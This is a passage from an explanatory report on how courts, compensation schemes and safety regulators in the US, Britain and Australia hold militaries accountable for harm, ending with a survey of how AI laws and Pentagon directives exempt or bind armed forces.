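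Outsiders could therefore inspect Groom Lake while it stayed secret, much as the Justice Department's lawyers had predicted in 1984. But the secrecy harmed the workers, who could not learn what had made them ill. Secrecy News (2006) later reported that the Air Force had put some of this kind of information online, in a safety manual for emergency crews that identified hazardous by-products. This makes the breadth of the original claim harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that the information was safe to release in 1995.

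### Suing the contractors

Private companies ran most of the weapons plants, and they had no sovereign immunity of their own. In 1983 the Tenth Circuit let landowners near Rocky Flats sue two contractors as well as the government, holding that federal nuclear law did not bar their claims under state law (Environmental Law Reporter, *McKay v. United States*, 1983). Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government covers its nuclear contractors' liabilities, so claimants also knew that a judgment against a contractor would be paid.

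The neighbours of three weapons sites brought the biggest of these cases.

| | Fernald, Ohio | Rocky Flats, Colorado | Hanford, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractors sued | National Lead of Ohio | Dow Chemical, Rockwell | DuPont, General Electric |
| Main harm claimed | Distress and lost property value | Lost property value | Thyroid and other disease |
| Filed | 1985 | 1990 | From 1990 |
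| Settled | 1989 | 2016 | By 2015 |
| Result | $78 million | $375 million | Two jury awards of about $545,000 in total, then private settlements |
| Who finally paid | DOE | DOE, by reimbursing the companies | DOE |

The Fernald case was the quickest and probably did the most good. The class included about 14,000 neighbours. The settlement paid for property damage, distress, and an 18-year programme of regular medical examinations that nearly 10,000 people joined. The neighbours did not have to prove that uranium had made anyone ill. Fernald's workers settled separately in 1994 for $15 million and medical monitoring.

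The Rocky Flats owners had to wait 26 years for a settlement. In 2006 a jury awarded them compensation and punitive damages, and by 2008 the judgment, with interest, came to $926 million. The appeals court threw it out in 2010 because the jury had been allowed to award compensation without finding actual damage to property or loss of its use, which the Price-Anderson Act required. In 2015 the same court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, ruled that the owners could still recover under state nuisance law. The companies settled in 2016.

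Thousands of people sued over Hanford after DOE released its records in 1986. Each claimant had to prove that radioactive iodine had caused a particular illness. A jury heard six sample claims in 2005, and only two of those claimants ever won. The government spent tens of millions of dollars on the companies' lawyers while it contested claims over releases from the 1940s, and many of the claimants died before the litigation ended.

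These suits avoided the immunity problem but did little to punish anyone. DOE paid from public funds, and most of the managers responsible had retired by then. The threat of a lawsuit gives a contractor that expects reimbursement little reason to spend money on safety unless DOE also cuts its fees or takes away its contract.

Congress and the courts have also made it harder to sue. In 1984 Congress made the United States the only defendant in suits over nuclear weapons tests, which in effect gave the testing contractors the government's defences. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987) upheld that change and applied the policy exception, so the claimants could sue neither the contractors nor the government.

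In 1988 the Supreme Court protected equipment makers too. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, had drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Since *Feres* already barred a suit against the Marines, neither the manufacturer nor the military could be held liable for a design that met these conditions.

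### Payment without a trial

After the downwinders lost in court, Congress compensated them through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 (RECA), which was designed as an alternative to suing. According to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page, claimants must show that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough and later developed a listed disease, but they need not prove that radiation caused it.

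In New Mexico, for example, a person qualifies for compensation if they spent a year in the state between September 1944 and November 1962 and were later diagnosed with one of about 19 cancers. *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the totals up to 24 August 2026.

| Group | Payment now | Approved | Denied | Pending | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
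| People downwind of tests | $100,000 | 31,175 | 5,329 | 21,891 | $1.75 billion |
| Participants at tests | $100,000 | 5,837 | 4,027 | 112 | $429 million |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | 9,812 | 5,165 | 1,203 | $980 million |
| People near wartime nuclear waste | $50,000 or more; $25,000 to survivors | 5,170 | 1 | 17,946 | $235 million |

The scheme is cheap to run. Lawyers can usually take only 2 percent of an award, and if the Justice Department doesn't decide a complete claim within a year, the claimant wins automatically. But county lines are a crude way to decide who qualifies. Someone whose cancer had nothing to do with fallout can collect $100,000, while a neighbour just over the line gets nothing.

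Eligibility also depends on politics. Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024. In July 2025 it revived RECA as part of a large budget law, raised the payments to people downwind and test participants, and added the fourth group. It also made people in New Mexico eligible, 80 years after the first atomic bomb exploded there. The Justice Department (2026) reports that people have filed more than 67,000 claims since the programme was revived, and that by mid-November 2026 it had approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible claimants.

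The programme will close to new claims on 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) criticised this expiry date for leaving survivors unsure whether Congress will renew its commitment. James Moylan, Guam's delegate in the House, introduced a bill in August 2026 to extend and widen the programme (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*).

In 2000 Congress created a separate scheme for people who had made the weapons. Congress acknowledged in the law that DOE had for decades helped its contractors fight workers' compensation claims. The Labor Department now pays $150,000, plus medical costs, to workers with certain cancers or with lung disease caused by beryllium, a metal used in warheads. Contractors' employees made ill by other toxic substances can receive up to $250,000 more. By 2025 the scheme had paid out more than $25 billion, far more than any of the lawsuits.

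For most cancers, the scheme does ask about cause, but in a way that favours the worker. Government scientists estimate the worker's radiation dose and the resulting relative risk *R*, which is the worker's risk of that cancer divided by the risk without the radiation. The probability that radiation caused the cancer is then

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If radiation doubled the risk, *R* is 2 and the probability is one half. The scheme pays if the probability reaches one half at the top of a 99 percent uncertainty range, so a worker can qualify even when the best estimate is well below one half. Where a plant's records are too poor to estimate doses, Congress allowed whole groups of workers to qualify automatically if they worked there for at least 250 days and have one of 22 cancers.

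### Camp Lejeune's return to court

In 2016 a federal judge dismissed the Camp Lejeune victims' suits because of *Feres*, the policy exception, and a North Carolina law that barred claims brought more than ten years after the polluter's last act. Congress responded in 2022 with the Camp Lejeune Justice Act, which allowed the victims to sue. Anyone who had spent at least 30 days at the base between August 1953 and the end of 1987, including before birth, had until August 2024 to file a claim, and the government could no longer plead its usual immunity.

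Claimants still have to show that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused their illness, and the judges ruled in 2024 that each claimant must show this for their own case, which is difficult. Federal researchers found acute myeloid leukaemia among Lejeune's service members at 1.38 times the rate at a comparable base. Under the formula above, that gives a probability of 28 percent, and even the top of the researchers' range, 1.85, gives only 46 percent. These figures are averages across people who drank a lot of contaminated water and people who drank little, so a heavily exposed marine may have a much better case. But that marine needs evidence, often from fifty years ago, of where they lived and what was in the tap water there.

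Many claimants lack that evidence. More than 75 percent of the claims reviewed so far did not have enough documents, according to *Federal court rejects Camp Lejeune settlement calculation challenge as documentation backlog grows* (Weston, 2026). Under this scheme, unlike the nuclear workers' scheme, claimants bear the consequences of missing records.

Since 2023, the government has offered a faster option. It pays between $100,000 and $550,000 for certain diseases without a trial, even to people who lived in parts of the base with clean water (The Washington Times, 2026). The same article put the face value of all the claims at over $335 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output, so the actual payout will be far less. A more typical figure is the $400,000 that Lori Freshwater received for her mother's death (Roll Call, *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing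 many victims*, 2026).

Published totals for these payments vary. In October 2026 President Trump told a campaign rally that his administration had delivered $1 billion in settlements. *Settling with one hand, litigating with other* (Short, 2026) reported payments of over $421 million and a further $175 million in settlements announced in March. Trump also promised to settle the remaining legitimate claims if Republicans kept both houses of Congress, and said that otherwise "there's no money".

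The first trial under the Camp Lejeune Justice Act opened on 26 October, and the claimants' lawyers proposed 25 conditions for a wider settlement (Weston, 2026, *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial begins as settlement talks advance*). The Justice Department had prepared to argue that the water did not cause the illnesses, even while it paid other people for the same diseases. The trial ended within days with no date for a ruling (Weston, 2026, *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends as deadline for global settlement*). The court had given both sides until 30 October to agree on how to settle the hundreds of thousands of remaining claims.

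### The Red Hill awards

Families who drank water contaminated by the Navy's fuel at Red Hill got to trial much sooner, because people could smell the fuel and the government admitted liability. The two sides disagreed about how much harm the fuel had done. Judge Leslie Kobayashi heard 17 sample claims by relatives of service members in the spring of 2024, and in May 2025 she awarded them about $680,000 in total. Individual awards ranged from $5,000 to a little over $104,000, far less than the families' lawyers had sought. She accepted that the fuel had made people ill at the time, but mostly found that the plaintiffs had not proved it caused their lasting conditions.

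If the other 7,500 or so claimants received the same average, about $40,000 each, the government would owe about $300 million. The damages had nothing to do with shutting the tanks, because they came more than three years after the decision to close the site. Within weeks of the November 2021 leak, Hawaii's health department had ordered the Navy to stop operations and prepare to drain the tanks, and in March 2022 the Secretary of Defense decided to close the site permanently.

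### Documents and delay

Defenders of these lawsuits argue that they are valuable mainly because they force agencies to hand over documents. Fernald is their strongest example, because records from the neighbours' lawsuit helped researchers work out how much uranium the plant had actually released. The owners at Rocky Flats also obtained documents, but a judge held DOE in contempt in 1995 for resisting.

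Plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to obtain documents only if the other side admits to having them. Utah ranchers sued in 1955 after thousands of sheep died following nuclear tests, and lost because government witnesses denied that fallout was responsible. More than twenty years later, a congressional investigation uncovered evidence the government had withheld. In 1982 the original judge, Sherman Christensen, concluded that officials had deceived his court, and he ordered a new trial, but the appeals court overruled him and the ranchers were never compensated.

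Most of the lawsuits also began after the hazard was public, so they added detail and sometimes a much better estimate of how bad the problem had been. Settlements limit how much lawsuits can reveal, since an agency that pays before trial usually avoids having its witnesses questioned in public.

Delay is the more serious weakness. Camp Lejeune's first trial began 39 years after the contamination ended, and Hanford's claimants sued over iodine that had decayed decades earlier. An award that late cannot prevent the harm, and because the Treasury rather than the agency pays, it probably does little to deter other agencies.

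The suits that lost may have achieved more than some that won. The downwinders' case gave Congress a judge's detailed findings that the government had been negligent, and Congress passed a compensation law about three and a half years after the downwinders lost on appeal. The dismissal of the Lejeune claims led to the 2022 Act. In both cases, Congress acted after judges had made clear that existing law offered the victims no compensation.

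Suits seeking a court order have a better record of preventing harm than suits for compensation. The Los Alamos and Groom Lake cases each brought outsiders into a site while it was still operating. Both cases depended on Congress having already passed a rule that applied to the site, allowed citizens to sue over violations, and waived the government's immunity.

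## Britain and Australia: workplace safety law in the armed forces

American workplace safety law excludes service members. British and Australian law covers them, so an officer planning a night exercise has to manage its risks under the same statute as a builder putting up scaffolding. When the armed forces break that law, Britain's regulator can only reprimand the Ministry of Defence (MOD), while Australian prosecutors can take the Department of Defence to a criminal court.

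### Crown immunity and the 1974 act

The British version of sovereign immunity is Crown immunity, the Crown being the legal name for the state. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 let people sue the Crown for negligence but excluded most service members. They could not sue over an injury caused by a colleague on duty or by military premises or equipment if a minister certified that it counted as a service injury for pension purposes. Parliament ended that bar in 1987, though not for earlier injuries, so British soldiers can now bring claims that American soldiers mostly cannot. A minister can revive the bar for a national emergency or for warlike operations abroad, but none has, even for Iraq or Afghanistan.

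Britain's main law on preventing injuries is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces. It requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 48* (1974) applies the Act's duties to the government (the Crown), but not its sections on enforcement notices, offences and penalties. Individual officials and soldiers can still be prosecuted. A minister can also exempt the Crown from the duties "in the interests of the safety of the State".

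HSE has filled this enforcement gap with administrative substitutes. Under the *MOD-HSE General Agreement Annex A* (2014), HSE can inspect military sites as part of its annual programme, in visits that range from half a day by one inspector to several days by a team. Inspectors who find a hazard can serve a Crown notice, but Kingsley Napley's *Crown Censure for the MoD after health and safety failings* (2020) describes Crown improvement notices as non-statutory. According to HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies*, nobody can prosecute a Crown body even for ignoring one.

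HSE can issue a Crown censure for a serious breach if the evidence would give a realistic prospect of convicting an ordinary employer. It summons the department to a hearing and publishes a record of the failure, but there is no fine.

HSE has recorded 46 censures since April 1999, and 26 of them were against the MOD or one of the services. Twelve of those 26 date from 2013 or later. Ten of the twelve followed training incidents, including four shootings and two diving deaths. The median gap between the incident and the censure was a little over three years, and the longest was nearly eight.

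A censure and the investigation behind it may be enough to get cheap repairs done. After a reversing lorry killed a delivery driver at an MOD site in Warwickshire, the site introduced marked parking bays, walkways and a one-way system. It's harder to find signs that censures have changed how the Army plans dangerous exercises. In August 2016, a bullet killed Private Conor McPherson during a night exercise on the Heely Dod range in Northumberland. HSE found that the Army had planned the exercise poorly, and issued its censure in May 2024. In January 2026 another service member died on the same range, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026). The military is still investigating that death, so its causes may turn out to be unrelated to those of McPherson's.

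Crown immunity also protects the MOD but not its contractors. In June 2017 a Challenger 2 tank's gun exploded on a range in Wales, killing two soldiers. Nine years later HSE authorised a censure of the MOD and a criminal charge against Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land. The company had produced the tank's safety case, which explains why the tank is safe enough to use, and the MOD was responsible for ensuring that the safety case was adequate. Neither step is a finding of guilt. If both cases succeed, the company will face a fine, while the MOD will receive a reprimand.

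Individual soldiers can also face harsher punishment than the MOD. A stray bullet killed Ranger Michael Maguire on the same Welsh ranges in 2012. HSE censured the MOD for failing to provide a safe system of work. In 2018 a court martial found the captain who had planned the exercise guilty of manslaughter, and he went to prison.

### Nimrod and the military's own regulators

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) called the loss "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*.

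The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why nobody had prevented the crash. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with an MOD project team. The research company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. They had finished the safety case about a year before the crash. The Independent reported Haddon-Cave's finding that their procedures were "riddled with errors" and that they had wasted the best chance to prevent the accident.

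He traced those errors to attitudes as much as to engineering. The Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, so the people reviewing it assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left many of the hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading the company's reports. QinetiQ was nominally the MOD's independent adviser, but it was also a contractor that wanted to keep its customer happy. Years of cuts and reorganisation had also shifted senior officers' attention from airworthiness to budgets.

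Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in December that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority under a three-star officer. That body, the Military Aviation Authority, opened in 2010. In 2015, the MOD merged it with the ministry's other safety regulators to form the Defence Safety Authority.

The Defence Safety Authority, which describes itself as independent, stands outside the commands it inspects. But an air marshal runs it, and its charter comes from the defence secretary, who also heads the department it regulates. A future defence secretary could rewrite the charter without Parliament's approval.

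Britain's Defence Safety Authority has more power than the American nuclear weapons board, which can only advise. In the year to March 2026, for example, its aviation arm stopped all crewed flying at one unit. The authority also criticises its own department in public. In its latest report, it rated safety assurance as "limited", the second-lowest of four grades, at five of the eight defence organisations in its summary table. It complained that unclear ownership of risk, poor risk assessment and weak supervision had recurred for three years, and that the MOD's senior safety committee had done little collectively about the authority's previous report.

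The services do sometimes respond to the authority's warnings. After it raised serious concerns about the submarine flotilla, it called the Navy's response "first-class". But the authority's open enforcement actions rose from 35 to 44 over the year, and one notice concerning the Navy's support ships dates from 2021. The authority was also still only planning to extend its own checks to tactical training on land, where it had seen the worst failures. HSE's censures suggest that it should have extended them much earlier.

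### Claims and prosecutions over combat

The hardest question for both kinds of regulator is what to do about war. The UK Supreme Court considered part of this question in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), which concerned British casualties in Iraq. One group of claims arose when a British tank fired on another in 2003, killing a corporal and injuring two other soldiers. The rest concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. The claimants said the MOD should have provided better equipment and training.

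The MOD relied on combat immunity, a doctrine under which nobody can sue over negligence in fighting an enemy. The judges let the claims go to trial by four votes to three. Lord Hope, for the majority, held that the immunity covers the fighting itself but does not automatically extend to earlier decisions about equipment and training. All seven judges agreed that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights can protect British soldiers abroad. The majority said courts must not impose unrealistic duties on commanders. The dissenters thought the ruling would lead courts to do so, because a judge cannot easily separate a decision about equipment from the fighting in which someone dies.

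No court ever ruled on whether the MOD had been negligent over the Land Rovers. In 2017 the defence secretary apologised to families for the delay in bringing in better-protected vehicles. Parliament later imposed a strict six-year limit on claims over injuries and deaths in overseas operations.

Parliament gave the military a wider exemption in criminal cases. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows unlimited fines against organisations whose gross management failures kill someone, and it expressly removes Crown immunity. But it excludes military operations in which troops face attack or violent resistance, along with preparation and direct support for those operations. It also excludes hazardous training considered necessary for them, and everything the special forces do. The MOD can therefore be prosecuted mainly over deaths in ordinary work in barracks, depots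 and workshops.

The training exclusion is the most disputed. Three reservists died after a test march in the Brecon Beacons, in Wales, in July 2013, and HSE found that the MOD had failed to plan for the heat. In 2016 the House of Commons defence committee asked the government to narrow the exclusion, and the government refused. Defenders of the exclusion argue that troops who have trained only in safe conditions are more likely to die in combat. That's a good reason to allow hard marches, but the organisers of a march in Wales can check the temperature and call it off, while a commander under fire usually can't call off an operation.

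### Criminal charges in Australia

Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 applies to the federal government and makes it liable for offences. Service members count as workers. A civilian regulator, Comcare, investigates, and an independent federal prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. An earlier act, from 1991, allowed much smaller penalties. Safety Solutions' *Defence fined over soldier's death in training exercise* reports a fine of A$220,000 under that act, close to the maximum of A$242,000, after a special forces soldier, Lance Corporal Mason Edwards, was fatally shot.

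The 2011 act has two exceptions for defence. The Chief of the Defence Force can, with a minister's approval, declare in writing that particular provisions do not apply to a named activity or to certain service members. The act also does not require anyone to do anything that would prejudice Australia's defence. This second exception needs no declaration and could in theory excuse a great deal, but Defence has still pleaded guilty in several training and maintenance cases.

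The largest fine among them followed the death of Private Jason Challis, who was 25 and had joined the Army ten months earlier. He was shot in the head and knee during an urban warfare exercise in the Northern Territory in 2017. Nobody had noticed that he was not with his team in the mock town, according to The New Daily's *Defence fined $1m over soldier’s death* (2021). Defence pleaded guilty to exposing a person to a risk of death or injury. The judge fined it A$1 million, and the maximum was A$1.5 million, according to Armitage's *Reasons for Decision* (2021).

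The second case concerned an air force technician who took his own life while on duty at the Williamtown base, near Newcastle, in July 2020. Defence pleaded guilty to failing to manage risks to his mental health. This was the first conviction of its kind for a federal employer, according to Comcare's *Defence convicted after RAAF worker's death* (2025). Defence admitted it had not trained supervisors who used a performance management tool. The court fined it A$188,000 and ordered it to publicise the offence, as Hamilton Locke's *Department of Defence convicted for failing to manage psychosocial risks* describes.

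Smaller cases have also reached court. Defence was fined A$300,000 over a 14-year-old cadet's injuries (Comcare, *WHS Act penalty after army cadet injured*, 2020) and A$350,000 over a maintenance accident in Townsville (Comcare, *Defence fined over safety failures at RAAF base*, 2021). In 2025 it was fined A$7,000 for reporting an injury late. The five fines total about A$1.85 million over nearly six years. Defence spends more than A$50 billion a year, so the amounts are unlikely to have influenced its leaders much.

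A conviction probably matters more for its publicity, and because a court has to examine the facts. In 2011 a bullet killed Fusilier Dean Griffiths in a mock compound at a range in Kent, in circumstances much like those of the Challis case. HSE's published entry on his death is one paragraph long, while the Australian judge's reasons run to 74 paragraphs. Prosecution was not much quicker than censure: the Challis case took about four years and the British censure five.

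### The Taipan crash

On the night of 28 July 2023, an Australian Army MRH-90 Taipan helicopter crashed into the sea off Queensland during an exercise, killing its crew of four. Comcare opened an investigation within days. It concluded that Defence had known of risks from fatigue and from the crew's TopOwl helmet displays, and had not taken practicable steps to control them. Comcare (2026) told a Senate committee in June that it had sent prosecutors two briefs of evidence. On 22 July 2025, days before the usual two-year time limit ran out, the prosecutors had declined to bring charges because they saw no reasonable prospect of conviction.

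A separate inquiry for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, led by the former judge Margaret McMurdo, reported in November 2026. It found that the main cause of the crash was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up. The Queenslander's *String of tragic flaws led to fatal helicopter crash* (2026) describes many earlier warnings. The Army's own testers had judged the helmet displays a safety risk, but nobody investigated further, partly because of tension between the testers and the aviation commanders. Army aviation had known about high fatigue since 2016. Captain Danniel Lyon, who died in the crash, had warned that administrative work was cutting into pilots' flying time and could lead to a death.

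The inquiry also found that the Defence Flight Safety Bureau, which had investigated the crash for the military, answered to the chain of command and could not act independently. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Defence Aviation Safety Investigation* calls the bureau's investigation "independent".

By 3 December the Chief of the Defence Force, Admiral Mark Hammond, had accepted almost all of McMurdo's recommendations, according to Australian Aviation's *Defence chief accepts recommendations from Taipan enquiry* (2026). The families have begun a class action against the government and the helicopter's manufacturer, Airbus, as The Nightly's *Taipan helicopter crash inquiry* reports. Charges remain possible because Comcare is still investigating and believes the inquiry's findings may extend the time limit.

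The threat of prosecution evidently did not get these hazards fixed, even though a court had fined Defence A$1 million less than two years before the crash. The case also shows a drawback of relying on criminal courts, since Australia's regulator must persuade a separate prosecutor, who must expect to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. HSE applies a similar test before issuing a censure, but its own lawyers make the judgement and no court has to agree.

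### Which system is safer?

Australia's law clearly provides stronger powers to punish, but the two countries' rules for operations are more similar than they appear. Both give military needs some priority in war and hold the armed forces to ordinary safety duties in most training. Britain's manslaughter law excludes certain types of military activity in advance, while an Australian declaration requires a named officer to decide which rules to lift and for whom. An outsider can challenge such a decision more easily than a standing exclusion.

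The evidence on accident rates is too limited to rank the two systems. Britain's Defence Safety Authority counted two confirmed safety-related deaths of service members in the year to March 2026, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two years. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance. A force that averaged four such deaths a year would still record two or fewer in roughly one year in four. The Taipan crash alone killed four people in Australia's force, which is less than half the size of Britain's, so one accident could reverse the ranking.

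The two forces also fly different aircraft, train in different climates and use different definitions of safety-related deaths. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they would give a steadier comparison, but only if both forces reported them reliably. Comcare's *Defence fined for WHS notification breach* (2025) reports that Defence received the A$7,000 fine because it had not immediately told the regulator about an incident that seriously injured a soldier at a Brisbane base.

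## How AI safety rules treat militaries now

British and Australian workplace law gives the armed forces safety duties as employers, but AI safety law mostly doesn't cover militaries. Europe and several American states have passed AI laws that put no duties on militaries, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) mainly follows AI rules that it or the president wrote.

The table sorts the main rules by how a military can escape them.

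| Rule | Who has duties under it | How it treats a military | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Leaves out military uses, and systems supplied only for them | Scope exclusion |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments that ratify it | Leaves out national defence | Scope exclusion |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Puts no duties on federal agencies | Scope exclusion |
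| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Puts no duties on federal agencies | Scope exclusion |
| White House budget office rules on agencies' AI | Federal agencies, including DoD | Leave out "national security systems" | Scope exclusion |
| DoD's directive on autonomous weapons | DoD | Applies, but DoD enforces it and can waive its reviews | Enforcement gap, case-by-case exemption |
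| 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI | DoD and the intelligence agencies | Applies, but no outsider can enforce it | Enforcement gap |

Access denial depends more on conduct than on how a rule is worded. The closest example so far is the US Department of Defense's handling of a February 2026 strike on an Iranian school.

### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a targeting system that a private contractor runs for an army. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. It adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

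Many AI systems have both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company sells software that spots people in drone footage. If it sells to mountain rescue teams as well as armies, the software has to meet whatever requirements the Act sets for it, because one of its purposes is civilian. The Act still does not restrict how armies use it. If the company sells only to armies, the Act does not apply until someone uses the software for a civilian purpose. A police force that borrowed it to watch a demonstration, for example, would have to make sure it complied.

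The wording is less clear about an army's office work. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but an army could argue that choosing recruits is a defence purpose. American workplace law draws the line differently, based on whether private firms do similar work.

The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, not the general-purpose models that companies build them on. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks, the developer must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer has an army among its customers, but they probably would not apply to a model built for one army and never put on the market.

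Few other places have binding rules for models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. It found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Like the American nuclear weapons board, almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

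The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence", a shorter and broader exclusion than the EU's. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although these activities are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty attaches no such condition to defence.

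### American laws and bills

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A state could not impose these duties on DoD without a waiver from Congress, and California did not try. California's law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not plan for harm that DoD might lawfully do with its model. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so DoD could in principle use a contract to release a supplier from some of its duties to the state.

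New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Some bills in Congress would also regulate developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models before their release. A law like that would cover a model that a company sells to both DoD and the public. It probably would not cover a model that DoD built for itself unless Congress expressly defined "person" to include the government, wording that was missing from the laws Ohio relied on in 1992.

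Other bills avoid the problem by naming DoD. In June 2026, *S. 4656* (Gillibrand, 2026) proposed rules for the department's "secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence", including a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced bills on military AI around the same time. These ideas had their best chance of becoming law as part of the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year.

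Since 2025, the White House budget office has required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to have people oversee it. The rules apply to DoD's payroll software but not to its national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence or for commanding troops, and equipment built into weapons.

### DoD's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's most detailed AI rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in 2012. The department last rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

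The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. A commander might satisfy the requirement by choosing where and when a weapon may search for targets, without seeing any of them.

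The directive's testing rules are more concrete. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. They must show that the weapon works as expected and that failures are unlikely to have serious consequences. They must test again after any change to the software.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the lawyers' separate check that the weapon is legal.

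Congress has added a few outside checks. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires DoD to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees, with its reason and expected duration, as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes. Members of Congress can object to a waiver but can't refuse it. The act also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models DoD uses and a steering committee on advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Senior Pentagon officials sit on that committee, so DoD still supervises itself under these requirements.

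The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is the nearest thing to an independent checker inside DoD. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That would leave the office with less money for harder work, because testing an autonomous weapon against a clever opponent is more difficult than testing an ordinary missile.

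The directive also covers only part of the military's AI. If software recommends a building as a target and a pilot bombs it, no autonomous weapon was involved, because a person chose to attack. The directive's reviews therefore do not apply to that software, even if the person simply accepted its recommendation. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the existing definitions need updating as DoD puts more AI into its weapons.

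### The memorandum that replaced the 2024 framework

Until June 2026, DoD had broader AI rules as well. In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House issued a framework with it. The framework banned some uses of AI, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other uses with serious consequences, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and have people oversee it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards, but only temporarily.

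On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the old memorandum and its "associated guidance". The new document does not name the framework, but it almost certainly rescinds it too, because the framework was the main guidance that accompanied the old memorandum.

Trump's memorandum requires national security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each of those terms. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also requires testing, but it leaves most of the detail to later documents. A governance policy and a classified annex were due by early September, and standard testing methods a month later. The governance policy is supposed to match the civilian rules for agencies "to the extent appropriate",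 so its drafters could keep much or very little of the old framework.

The White House argued that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Both sides can find support in the text. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use at every level, but states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an official who ignores it answers only to superiors.

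The memorandum gave DoD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how DoD would protect service members and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and it is unclear whether DoD met it.

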